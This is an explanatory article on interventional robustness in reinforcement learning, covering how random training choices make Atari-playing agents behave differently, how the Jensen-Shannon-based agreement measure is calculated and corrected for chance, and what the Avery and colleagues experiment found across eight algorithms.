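# Interventional robustness: how much incidental training choices change what reinforcement-learning agents do

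## Why one training recipe produces many different agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Chance enters this process at several points. The training software fills the agent's neural network with random starting values, makes the agent try random actions, and replays its past experience in random order. As a result, two agents from the same training recipe can act differently in the same situation, even if both are good at the task. Interventional robustness measures how similarly such agents act after a researcher deliberately alters their situation, for instance by deleting an enemy from a video game. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) defined the measure in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* and applied it to agents that play Atari games. They found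 that high scores did not guarantee similar actions.

### How an agent learns to play Space Invaders

Space Invaders, one of the games in that experiment, illustrates the basic terms. The player slides a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending invaders, which fire back, while a few shelters give cover. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the cannon, invaders, shots and shelters. The Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders*, the reference entry for the research version of the game, lists six *actions*: do nothing, fire, move right, move left, and each move combined with firing. Destroying an invader earns a *reward* in points, with more points for the back rows. The total reward an agent collects is its *return*, which in a game is the score. Most training algorithms discount later rewards slightly, so a point now counts for more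 than a point a minute from now.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. One common way to learn a policy is to estimate each action's Q-value, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), to make these estimates from the last four screen images, with one output for each action. A *greedy* policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, whereas a *stochastic* policy gives each action a probability and samples from them. A very small change in the estimated Q-values can change which action a greedy policy takes. Suppose the network rates moving left at 10.2 and firing at 10.1. The agent moves left every time it meets that state, but if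 an update raises the estimate for firing by 0.2, it fires every time instead.

The network's first estimates are meaningless because its weights start out random. Training improves the estimates one step at a time. After an action brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, the algorithm computes a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. It adjusts the weights to move the old estimate towards the target. The target contains one of the network's estimates, so an early error can pass into later estimates.

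An agent that always took its top-rated action would seldom find out whether another was better. To make their agent explore, Mnih and colleagues had it take a random action with probability ε and its top-rated action otherwise. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and kept it there. The software stored the agent's experience from the most recent million frames in a *replay buffer* and picked 32 of the stored steps at random for each update.

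### Pipelines, incidental choices and runs

A *training pipeline* is everything that stays constant when a developer trains several agents: the environment, the algorithm, the network architecture and the settings. An *incidental choice* is something that varies between runs but isn't part of the pipeline's design, such as the initial weights, the order of the data or the particular exploratory actions. Many of these follow from the random seed, a number that determines the sequence a random-number generator produces. A *training run* is one execution of the pipeline with its incidental choices fixed, and it yields one policy. (Avery and colleagues call this fixed configuration a "pipeline instance".) Because the incidental choices are random, a pipeline defines a probability distribution over policies, and each retraining draws a new policy from it.

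Researchers partly decide for themselves which choices belong to the pipeline and which are incidental. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of research on equally good models, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) sort developers' decisions into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Their standard example of an arbitrary decision is the seed, but they add that most decisions mix the three types. A researcher who lets the learning rate vary between runs will probably find a wider spread of policies than one who fixes it.

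Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) show in *GzDRL* how much the random seed can affect training. They trained a simulated quadrotor to hover using PPO, a standard algorithm. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint, and every run had a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds produced no identical networks, and their final returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. The spread in returns shows that these policies behaved differently. The difference in weights alone would not show this, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weights without changing what it computes.

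Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable only if the software and hardware are also deterministic. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced the sources of chance in DQN to graphics-processor arithmetic, the environment, exploratory actions, initial weights, the sampling of past experience, and the random number of idle moves at the start of each game. When they controlled all of these, separate runs ended with identical weights, though the same program can still give a different result on a different processor. Chance is harder to control on physical robots. Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran one configuration ten times on a real robot arm with the same seed, and the last three runs diverged from the first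 seven. In the arm's simulator, the ten learning curves stayed close together. The researchers suspected physical causes such as delayed sensor readings but did not identify the fault.

### How one early action changes what an agent learns

Two DQN runs on Space Invaders might differ only in one exploratory action. A few seconds into the first game, agent A moves left at random and happens to avoid a shot, while agent B fires and loses a life. Their replay buffers now hold different frames, so the next updates change the two networks in slightly different ways. Each network uses the same weights to estimate action values in every state, so the updates also change its estimates for states that neither agent has seen. In some of those states, two actions had nearly equal values, and their order now flips. The agents then go to different parts of the screen, collect different experience there,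 and learn from it.

Mnih and colleagues described the feedback loop behind this. If the best-rated action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data. Their replay buffer reduces this effect by averaging over many past versions of the policy, but doesn't remove it. Nagarajan and colleagues call the growth of small early differences a "cascading effect" and consider it the reason deep reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to chance.

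Neural networks can amplify small differences even without the loop through the data, so an agent in a game is exposed to both kinds of amplification. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied networks outside reinforcement learning, with training data that did not depend on what the network did. They copied a partly trained network, perturbed the copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two to distinct solutions, meaning that blending their weights gave a network with a higher error than either. The same small change later in training did not have this effect.

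Early experience can also do lasting damage. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on only those points, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new steps, it had still not recovered. In a second experiment, a fresh network learned quickly from a failing agent's data. The data were therefore good enough to learn from, but the old network had lost the ability to use them. Nikishin and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on early experience. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later research has turned to measurable causes inside the network, such as neurons that have stopped responding. The experiment doesn't show much about how often such damage happens, because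 nobody would train a real agent on 100 data points for so long.

### Four properties that go by similar names

Researchers use "stability", "reliability" and "robustness" for several properties of reinforcement learning, and a pipeline can have one of them without the others.

An agent's policy can keep changing during training even after its score has levelled off. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that in a typical DQN run on Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. Late in training, when performance no longer changed, the figure was still about 5%. This was much faster than practitioners expected. When the researchers asked more than 50 of them how many updates it takes to change 10% of greedy actions, the median answer was 1,000. Near-ties between actions explain part of the churn, since an algorithm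 that widens the gap between the best Q-value and the rest reduced it substantially. Even within a single run, then, the final agent's actions depend partly on when training stops.

Most studies of reproducibility examine whether training runs with different seeds reach similar returns, but agents with similar returns can still act differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish variance in return from divergence in behaviour, and point out that policies with similar returns can differ in how and when they fail.

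In this field, "robustness" usually means getting good return in changed environments. An agent that is robust in this sense still scores well in Space Invaders after a shelter is removed. The definition doesn't specify how the agent must behave, so one agent may dodge the shots while another hides under the next shelter.

Interventional robustness measures how similarly agents from different training runs act in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten agents that cope equally well without the shelter would get a low value if some dodged and others hid, while ten that all pushed left into the edge of the screen would get the maximum value despite scoring badly. A high value is therefore worth little by itself. Hussing and colleagues likewise warn that a pipeline could achieve perfect consistency by always returning the same constant policy.

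Avery and colleagues measure this similarity in altered states because agents can look more alike in familiar states than they are. The Atari games are entirely deterministic, so an agent can reach a top score by memorising a sequence of moves, as the Farama Foundation's documentation notes. Agents that have memorised much the same sequence will agree while the game follows its usual course, but their differences appear when something is missing or out of place.

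The name also has an unrelated use. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) proposed an "interventional robustness score" for representation learning, in which a network compresses images into a small set of features. The score measures how far features meant to capture one property, such as an object's shape, shift when an irrelevant property changes, such as its colour. It doesn't involve agents or actions, or compare separate training runs.

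### Equally good and still different

A pipeline is *underspecified* if it can return policies that perform equally well but behave differently. The idea comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and the problem gives no reason to prefer one. If a pipeline selects models only by their score on data like the training data, arbitrary details such as the seed determine which high-scoring model it returns. In tests on applications from medical imaging to language processing, models that differed only in such details behaved differently on inputs designed to probe them. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the *Rashomon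 effect*, a term Leo Breiman brought into the field in 2001. It refers to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting but equally plausible accounts. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, instead reserve the term for policies that act identically and differ only internally, which is nearly the reverse of the case that matters here.

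Return underspecifies a policy because it adds up rewards only from the states the agent visits and doesn't directly constrain its actions elsewhere. This underspecification can lower interventional robustness, but agents that have learned little may also act differently from one another. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low value alone whether a pipeline has found several good strategies or none.

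### Who needs agents to act alike

Avery and colleagues give three reasons to care about consistent actions, all concerning what happens when a developer replaces one agent with another from the same pipeline. The first is engineering. In their example, turn-signalling software relies on a self-driving agent's decisions, so it may fail if a retrained agent handles a junction differently, even though nobody has changed the signalling software. Users also expect a car to drive much as it did before an update.

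Their third reason concerns counterfactual explanations, which explain an action by identifying a change in the situation that would have altered it. An explanation tool might add a stop sign to a simulated junction and, if the car then stops, identify the sign as the cause. If other agents from the same pipeline drive on or turn right, Avery and colleagues consider the explanation invalid. That seems too strong for the tested car, which did stop because of the sign. But the explanation can't be reliably extended to later versions of the car, which is a practical problem wherever people keep relying on it after an update. Ganesh and colleagues report the same difficulty in supervised learning, where counterfactual explanations from one good model often don't hold for another.

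Hussing and colleagues add that a developer who adjusts the reward, retrains the agent and sees better behaviour can't tell whether the adjustment or the new seed caused the improvement, and that a safety test of the old agent may reveal little about the new one.

Avery and colleagues accept that a training pipeline can be fine without producing consistent agents if all that counts is performance in familiar conditions. They also concede that agents might follow the same broad strategy through different individual moves, which their measure would count as inconsistency. They think this is unlikely but did not test it. How much these differences would matter depends on who relies on the agent. A passenger may not notice if the car brakes half a second earlier than it used to, but signalling software that reads each action could go wrong because of that change.

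## How interventional robustness is defined and calculated

Avery and colleagues define interventional robustness as "how much variability is introduced into learned policies" by incidental choices during training. To calculate it as a number, R, they collect game states, alter them, and compare the next actions of N agents from separate training runs. Each step has its own algorithm.

### Collecting states and altering them

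The first algorithm has an extra agent, which is not among the N being compared, play the game. It then picks K states from that agent's *trajectory*, the sequence of states the agent passed through. All N agents then face the same K states. If each agent played its own game instead, the games would soon differ, and a researcher could not tell whether two agents chose different actions because of their policies or because of their situations.

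The sampled states depend on where the extra agent goes. If it spends its games under the left-hand shelter, the K states will show little of the right-hand side of the screen. Hussing and colleagues base their own measure of consistency on states pooled from test runs of all ten agents they compare. They count the states an agent visits as part of its behaviour, and point out that policies can vary widely in states they rarely visit while staying consistent along the paths they follow. Avery and colleagues are interested in unfamiliar states as well as familiar ones, so they use the extra agent's trajectory only as a starting point.

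The second algorithm makes M + 1 versions of each state. It applies a different intervention to each of M versions, for example by removing an invader or a shelter, and leaves one version unchanged, which is called the *null intervention*. This requires a game whose internal state a researcher can edit. *Toybox* (2019) describes a set of Atari-like games built for such experiments. A researcher can pause any of these games at any point, export and modify its state, and resume play from the new state.

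Agents such as DQN act on the last four screen images, so software that removes an invader can edit only the newest image or all four. Editing only the newest leaves the invader in the other three, as though it had just vanished, while editing all four removes every trace of it. These inputs can lead to different actions, so anyone who repeats the measurement needs to know which one the agents received.

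### From ten actions to one number

The third algorithm takes one action from each of the N agents in each of the (M + 1) × K resulting states. The agents don't continue from there, so each comparison covers a single decision. The algorithm then uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, d, to calculate how much the agents differ.

The divergence is built from *entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. If each action a has probability p(a), the entropy is

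H = −Σ p(a) log2 p(a),

where the sum runs over all actions. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain, 1 bit when two actions are equally likely, and log2 k when k actions are equally likely. For N probability distributions P1 to PN with equal weights, the general formula in infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a page of software documentation, becomes

d = H((P1 + … + PN)/N) − (H(P1) + … + H(PN))/N.

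In words, d is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the entropies. The first term is the uncertainty about the next action for someone who doesn't know which of the N agents is playing. The second is the average uncertainty for someone who does know. Their difference is therefore the average amount of information, in bits, that knowing the agent provides about its action. If all agents have the same distribution, knowing which one is playing doesn't help predict the action, so d is 0.

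Sahoo and Wong (1988), in *Generalized Jensen Difference Based on Entropy Functions*, proved that this divergence can never exceed the entropy of the weights. With N equal weights, that entropy is log2 N. The divergence reaches this maximum when every agent takes a different action. Dividing by the maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a scale from 0 to 1:

R = 1 − d / log2 N.

The calculation is simpler when each agent contributes one action. The algorithm then treats each agent as certain to take its action, which is exact for a greedy policy. Each agent's own entropy is therefore 0, so the second term of d disappears, leaving only the entropy of the votes (the share of agents that chose each action).

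Take ten greedy agents, for which log2 N is 3.32. If all ten fire, d is 0 and R is 1. If seven fire and three move left, then

d = −0.7 log2 0.7 − 0.3 log2 0.3 = 0.88,

and R is 1 − 0.88/3.32, or 0.73. If five fire and five move left, d is exactly 1 bit and R is 0.70. Two opposed camps of equal size thus still score 0.70, although two agents picked at random from the ten would disagree more often than not. The reason is that the bottom of the scale stands for ten different actions, and a split between only two actions is a long way from that. R is also much more sensitive to the first dissenter than to later ones. One agent breaking ranks lowers R from 1 to 0.86, while going from a 7–3 split to a 5–5 split lowers it by less than 0.04.

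If policies are stochastic, one draw per agent gives a noisy result. Avery and colleagues therefore repeat the draw T = 30 times in each state and average the values of R.

### The matrix of states and interventions

The three algorithms produce a matrix with a column for each state and a row for each intervention. The top row is the null intervention. The invented example below shows how many of ten greedy agents might choose each action in three states of Space Invaders, with the resulting R after each set of counts.

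| Intervention | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10–0: 1.00 | 7–3: 0.73 | 5–5: 0.70 |
| Remove an invader | 10–0: 1.00 | 7–3: 0.73 | 9–1: 0.86 |
| Remove a shelter | 7–3: 0.73 | 4–3–3: 0.53 | 5–5: 0.70 |

A low R in a lower row doesn't by itself show that the intervention divided the agents, because they may have disagreed already. Avery and colleagues therefore also subtract the value for the unaltered state, at the top of each column, from the values below it. Removing the shelter in state 1 gives a difference of −0.27, so the agents' agreement there depended on the shelter. In state 3 the same intervention gives an R of 0.70 and a difference of 0, because the agents were already split. Removing an invader in state 3 raises R by 0.16, which could happen if the agents had been divided over whether to shoot that invader or avoid it.

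Neither R nor the difference shows whether the agents reacted to the intervention. Suppose ten agents all fire in the unaltered state. R is 1 and the difference is 0 whether they all keep firing after the shelter disappears or all switch to dodging. To find out whether the intervention affected the agents, a researcher has to compare each agent's actions before and after it.

Choosing interventions requires knowledge of the game, and games with different objects need different lists of interventions. Changing something irrelevant to the next move, such as removing a distant invader, will usually reproduce the top row. A drastic change can create a screen that normal play would never produce, and disagreement on that screen may be weak evidence of how the agents would behave in use. The best choice depends on the purpose of the measurement. An engineer who worries about missing road signs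 would learn more from removing road signs than from turning the sky green.

The average over the matrix also depends on this list. If most interventions remove distant invaders, the average will mostly reflect how much the agents agree in unaltered states, even if they disagree sharply when a shelter is missing. Two studies that intervene on different things can therefore report different averages for the same agents.

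Every cell also uses the same N agents, so one unusual agent out of ten can lower values throughout the matrix. Adding more states won't reveal whether another ten agents would have agreed better, because that requires more training runs. Training takes most of the computation, since evaluating ten greedy agents with 20 interventions and 30 states takes only 6,300 decisions.

### What counts as a different action

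R treats actions as unrelated labels, so in Space Invaders, moving left differs from moving left while firing as much as it differs from moving right. This can be misleading in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* reference entry lists four actions: do nothing, fire, move right and move left. Firing serves the ball but has no effect once the ball is in play. If five agents then do nothing and five fire, all ten paddles stay still, yet R is 0.70.

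A researcher could replace the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a measure that accounts for how much two actions differ, such as the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This requires setting a distance between every pair of actions, and *HyperMARL* (2024), a paper on training groups of agents, notes that such distances may not be easy to define when actions are discrete. In a simple game, a researcher could instead merge actions that have the same effect in a given state before counting the votes.

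The measure also gives every disagreement the same weight, regardless of how much the choice of action matters. In Breakout, the player often has time to move either way and come back while the ball is travelling away from the paddle, but a wrong move loses a life when the ball is about to pass it. A 5–5 split scores 0.70 in both cases. Similarly, an agent that rates firing slightly above moving left counts the same as one that rates it far above. Some low values of R may therefore come from states where the agents had little reason to prefer one action over another.

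### How high randomly acting agents score

R can reach 0 only if all N agents take different actions, which is impossible when the game offers fewer than N actions. Breakout has four actions, so the most even split of ten agents is 3–3–2–2, which gives an R of 0.41. Amidar, a maze game, has ten actions according to the Farama Foundation's *Amidar* entry, so ten agents can all choose differently and R can reach 0. A value of 0.41 therefore means the greatest possible disagreement in Breakout but some agreement in Amidar.

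A more useful reference point is the *chance level*, the average R that agents would get by choosing actions independently and uniformly at random. To derive it, let n_a be the number of agents that choose action a. The share of votes for that action is n_a/N, so the entropy of the votes is

d = log2 N − (1/N) Σ n_a log2 n_a,

where an action with no votes contributes 0. Substituting this into the definition of R gives

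R = Σ n_a log2 n_a / (N log2 N).

If every agent picks one of k actions at random, each n_a follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability 1/k. All k terms in the sum have the same expected value, and expected values add up even when the counts depend on one another. The result is

chance level = (k/N) · E[n log2 n] / log2 N, with n ~ Binomial(N, 1/k).

For ten agents in Space Invaders, which has six actions, E[n log2 n] is 1.94. Multiplying this by 6/10 and dividing by 3.32 gives a chance level of 0.35. The chance level is 0.47 with four actions and 0.23 with ten.

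These predictions fit agents that have barely started to learn. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, agents using Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, had an average interventional robustness of 0.470 in Breakout, 0.350 in Space Invaders and 0.233 in Amidar after 50,000 frames of training, close to the formula's values of 0.472, 0.351 and 0.232.

The number of actions thus changes R even when agents have learned nothing, which makes raw values hard to compare between games. The following correction puts them on a more comparable scale:

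corrected R = (R − chance level) / (1 − chance level).

The correction gives 0 for agents that agree only as much as random ones would, 1 for identical actions, and a negative value for agents that agree less than chance. Statisticians use the same kind of adjustment to measure agreement between people sorting items into categories. A raw value of 0.50 becomes 0.05 in Breakout, barely better than chance, but 0.35 in Amidar. The table applies the correction to the two splits from the earlier example, again for ten agents.

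| Game | Actions | Lowest possible R | Chance level | 7–3 split, corrected | 5–5 split, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 4 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Amidar | 10 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

For a fixed number of agents in a single game, the correction rescales the results without changing their order, so it can't change which of two algorithms is more consistent in Breakout. It matters when comparing games, averaging over them, or judging whether a particular value is high.

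The number of agents also affects R. An even split between two actions gives 0.50 with four agents, 0.70 with ten and 0.85 with a hundred, although the disagreement is the same in each case. A hundred agents choosing actions at random in Breakout would average 0.70, the same value as an even split among ten agents. Raw values of R are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of agents. The correction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since an even split in Breakout has a corrected value of 0.43 with ten agents and 0.49 with a hundred.

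The chance level also assumes that random agents choose every action equally often. If ten Space Invaders agents ignored the screen, fired 80% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other five actions at random, they would average about 0.75, higher than the score for a 7–3 split. To allow for this, a researcher could calculate a stricter baseline from how often the agents choose each action across all the states. Agreement above that baseline would show that the agents respond similarly to particular states, rather than just favouring the same action overall.

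### Policies that act at random by design

Taking one action per agent works for greedy policies but can understate the robustness of stochastic ones. Suppose ten Space Invaders agents have identical policies that give all six actions the same probability. By the verbal definition, their interventional robustness should be perfect, because the incidental training choices had no effect on their policies. The general divergence formula gives the same result. The average distribution equals each individual one, so the two terms cancel, d is 0 and R is 1. But the algorithm draws only one action from each agent, and the ten actions scatter over the six options, so R averages 0.35, the chance level.

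Repeating the draw 30 times makes the result less noisy, but the average still approaches 0.35, the expected value of each repetition, instead of 1. The error comes from treating one drawn action as the agent's whole policy, which sets the second term of the divergence to 0. That term was supposed to remove each agent's own randomness from the comparison, so without it the algorithm counts that randomness as a difference between agents.

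The same problem occurs with less extreme policies. Ten identical agents that fire with probability 0.8 and move left with probability 0.2 get an average R of 0.81. Ten greedy agents, nine that fire and one that moves left, get 0.86. The first group scores lower even though only the second contains a real difference between training runs.

One reason to compare single actions is that software responding to an agent has to deal with the action the agent takes, and an unexpected action can cause trouble whether it comes from retraining or from a random draw. Avery and colleagues also describe a robust training procedure as one whose agents "take very similar actions under intervention", which fits this reading. But comparing single actions can't show how much of the variation comes from training, which is what they set out to find. It also tends to give an algorithm that produces stochastic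 policies a lower R than one that produces greedy policies, even if their training runs are equally consistent.

Comparing full action distributions fixes this problem. A stochastic agent's network normally gives a probability for every action, so a researcher can put these probabilities straight into the formula for d without sampling actions. R stays the same for greedy agents. Other researchers already compare policies this way. *HyperMARL* uses the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between agents' action distributions, while Hussing and colleagues use the related KL divergence for each pair of training runs.

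If a researcher can observe only actions, the solution is to draw many from each agent before comparing the agents. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) does this for agents that play together in groups. In each state, its method samples each agent's action repeatedly, records how often each action occurs, and compares these frequencies between agents using total variation distance, another measure of how far two distributions differ. The method therefore estimates each agent's policy before making any comparison, whereas Avery and colleagues compare single actions and then average the comparisons.

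Comparing action frequencies from the same 30 draws per agent would remove most of the error. For the ten identical agents that choose uniformly among six actions, this gives an R of about 0.97. R stays slightly below 1 because the frequencies still differ by chance, and more draws would bring it closer to 1.

Comparing full distributions also has a drawback, because ten agents that all press buttons at random now score a perfect 1. The chance correction doesn't fix this, since it only works if random agents score low. A researcher can show how random the agents are by reporting the average entropy of their policies alongside R. The random Space Invaders agents would have an entropy of 2.58 bits, the maximum for six actions. Greedy agents that always take the same action would also have an R of 1, but their entropy would be 0.

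## The Atari experiment: eight algorithms in three games

Avery and colleagues calculated R for eight training algorithms in Space Invaders, Amidar and Breakout, 24 training pipelines in all. They compared ten agents from each pipeline on 30 states taken from games played by an additional agent. They applied 88 interventions to each state in Space Invaders, 70 in Amidar and 39 in Breakout. Including the unaltered states, the ten agents faced 2,670 situations in Space Invaders, 2,130 in Amidar and 1,200 in Breakout. Avery and colleagues repeated the measurement at five checkpoints, from 50,000 to 10 million frames of training, to see how agreement changed as the agents learned.

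### The algorithms

Two of the eight algorithms, A2C and PPO, learn the probability of each action directly, so their policies are stochastic. The other six estimate Q-values and take the action with the highest value.

| Algorithm | How it learns |
|---|---|
| A2C | Makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than a second network had predicted |
| PPO | Works like A2C, but limits how far each update can change the policy |
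| DQN | Estimates Q-values from past experience, replayed in random order |
| DDQN | Changes DQN so that one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value |
| C51 | Estimates how likely each of 51 levels of return is, where DQN estimates only the expected return |
| Rainbow | Adds six extensions to DQN, including the ideas behind DDQN and C51 |
| VQN | Estimates Q-values without a replay buffer |
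| VSARSA | Works like VQN, but learns from the next action the agent takes instead of the best one available |

DDQN corrects a bias in DQN, whose target uses the highest of several noisy estimates and therefore tends to be too high. The lecture notes *CNNs and Deep Q Learning* (Tan and Brunskill, 2018) report that both algorithms performed comparably to a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined DQN with six separately proposed extensions and achieved the best results on the Atari benchmark at the time.

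VQN and VSARSA are much simpler. The V stands for "vanilla", because they leave out most of the additions that made DQN successful. rlforge's *SARSA Agent* documentation explains that SARSA is sensitive to how the agent explores because it learns from the action actually taken. If random moves often make an agent run into an enemy, SARSA will lower its estimates for actions that bring the agent near enemies, even if a careful player could pass safely.

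Avery and colleagues used ready-made versions of these algorithms from the autonomous-learning-library, a software package. According to the package's *Benchmark Performance*, an agent in its standard Atari set-up chooses an action once every four frames. If Avery and colleagues counted frames in the same way, their agents had made 2.5 million decisions by the last checkpoint. The agents were still at an early stage compared with those in the package's own benchmark, which runs for 40 million frames, and those of Hessel and colleagues, who trained for 200 million.

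The same set-up also replaces every positive reward with 1. In Space Invaders, back-row invaders are worth more points, but an agent trained this way gets the same reward for any invader, so it has no reason to aim for the valuable ones. Two agents can earn the same training reward while shooting different invaders and finishing with different scores.

### Games that a researcher can edit

The usual Atari software gives researchers little control over what is in a game, so Avery and colleagues used Toybox. It contains new versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Amidar, a maze game in which the player tries to walk every path while avoiding enemies. Toybox's developers couldn't copy the originals exactly because the source code isn't public. To check how close they had come, they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on both versions of each game. The agents' scores and rankings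 were similar across versions, except that Space Invaders scores weren't comparable because Toybox includes only that game's first level.

Removing an invader or a shelter is a simple intervention in Space Invaders. Toybox's creators tried more elaborate ones in the other two games, and their results show that some changes reveal less than others. In Breakout, they removed all but one brick from a column to see whether agents would aim at the last brick and open a tunnel to the top of the screen. The agents hit the ball to much the same places however the bricks were arranged. If the agents in the experiment by Avery and colleagues also paid little attention to the bricks, removing bricks would seldom change their actions, and R would stay close to its value in the unaltered state.

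Another test changed the direction of the ball. A ball that moves exactly sideways never reaches the paddle or the bricks, so ten agents might choose quite different actions without affecting the score.

In Amidar, enemies seem to travel in fixed loops, which Toybox reproduces with a list of positions. If a researcher moves an enemy, it jumps back to its loop at the next step unless the researcher also changes the rule for its movement. This doesn't affect R, which depends only on the agents' next action. Fixed loops also let an agent memorize a safe route during training without learning to watch the enemies. Such an agent would probably keep to its route if an enemy suddenly appeared in front of it.

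### Agreement in Space Invaders

The table shows the average R across all altered states in Space Invaders after 10 million frames. The third column corrects these values for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than random actions would give. The last column gives a split of ten agents that would produce a similar R in a single state.

| Algorithm | Average R | Corrected R | Comparable split |
|---|---|---|---|
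| VQN | 0.937 | 0.90 | between 10–0 and 9–1 |
| VSARSA | 0.775 | 0.65 | 8–2 |
| Rainbow | 0.636 | 0.44 | 7–2–1 |
| C51 | 0.468 | 0.18 | 5–2–2–1 |
| DDQN | 0.423 | 0.11 | 4–2–2–2 |
| A2C | 0.379 | 0.04 | 4–3–1–1–1 |
| DQN | 0.358 | 0.01 | 4–2–2–1–1 |
| PPO | 0.324 | −0.04 | 3–2–2–2–1 |

DQN's raw value of 0.358 is barely above the 0.351 that ten agents pressing buttons at random would average, though without the correction it could be mistaken for modest agreement. A2C is only slightly further from chance, and PPO is below it. C51's raw value of 0.468 indicates some agreement in Space Invaders, but the same value would become 0.31 after correction in Amidar and about 0 in Breakout.

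Some of this disagreement may be harmless. In Space Invaders, the cannon can't fire again until its last shot has left the screen, so moving left and moving left while firing often have the same effect. But this can't explain an average R as low as DQN's 0.358. If all ten agents move the same way and differ only in whether they fire, R is at least 0.70, the value for a 5–5 split. The lowest possible R in any state of this game is 0.24, so DQN's average means that all ten agents chose the same movement in at most about a quarter of the altered states.

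A2C and PPO are harder to interpret because R counts the randomness of their stochastic policies as disagreement. An average close to A2C's 0.379 could in principle come from ten identical policies that each fired 31% of the time and otherwise chose evenly among the other five actions.

This can't explain PPO's result. Identical policies agree least when they give every action the same probability, and even then they average 0.351 in this game. PPO's average is lower, so its agents must have favoured different actions in the same states. Chance in drawing the actions is unlikely to explain the gap, because the average covers 2,640 altered states. Training therefore produced different PPO policies, although R doesn't separate the disagreement due to those differences from the disagreement due to each policy's randomness.

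### How agreement changed during training

For DQN and its close relatives, R began near 1, then dropped, and later recovered only partly, so separate agents did not act steadily more alike as they learned the same game.

The agents agreed early on because all ten were repeating the same default action, not because of skill. A likely cause is that the untrained networks gave every action the same Q-value. The software usually breaks such a tie by choosing the first action on the list, which in these games is to do nothing.

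The agents may not have started learning by the first checkpoint, at 50,000 frames. DQN normally fills part of its replay buffer before it makes any updates. Learning starts after 80,000 frames in Google's baseline settings for these algorithms, and after 200,000 in the originally published settings for DQN. If the autonomous-learning-library has a similar delay, the measurement at the first checkpoint describes untrained networks.

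Once learning starts, each network adjusts its estimates using different experience, so the ties break differently in each run and R falls. R probably recovers later because all the agents are learning about the same game. An invader's shot is dangerous to every agent, so more of them should dodge as their estimates improve.

Rainbow followed a different pattern, with an average R within 0.002 of the chance level in all three games after 50,000 frames. This close match suggests that the untrained agents' choices changed from state to state almost at random. If each agent had instead picked a favourite button at random and pressed it in every state, every state would have shown the same split. The average would then have depended on which buttons the ten agents happened to favour, and in Space Invaders it would typically have missed the chance level by about 0.07. The agents' choices may have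 varied because one of Rainbow's six extensions adds random noise to the network's weights to make the agent explore.

By 10 million frames, Rainbow's average in Space Invaders had risen from 0.350 to 0.636, or from 0 to 0.44 after correction. These agents started at chance, so their later agreement can't be left over from a shared default action. Rainbow's result is therefore the experiment's best evidence that separate training runs can learn similar behaviour. But part of the increase could come from a general tendency to fire, which would make agents agree without responding to the same features of the screen.

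VQN and VSARSA show how misleading such habits can be. Their results in Amidar include average R values of 0.120, 0.591 and 0.858. Each average covers 2,100 altered states, yet each is within 0.001 of the value for a single split of ten agents:

| Average R in Amidar | Matching split | Corrected R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 2–2–1–1–1–1–1–1 | −0.15 |
| 0.591 | 7–1–1–1 | 0.47 |
| 0.858 | 9–1 | 0.82 |

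An average over so many states is unlikely to match a single split this closely unless the agents split the same way in almost every state. The simplest explanation is that each agent always pressed one button, whatever was on the screen. In that case, 0.858 describes nine agents pressing the same button and a tenth pressing another, 0.120 describes ten agents spread over eight buttons, and none of them could find its way around a maze. The chance correction doesn't reveal this problem, because nine agents repeating one useless action still agree far more than random agents would.

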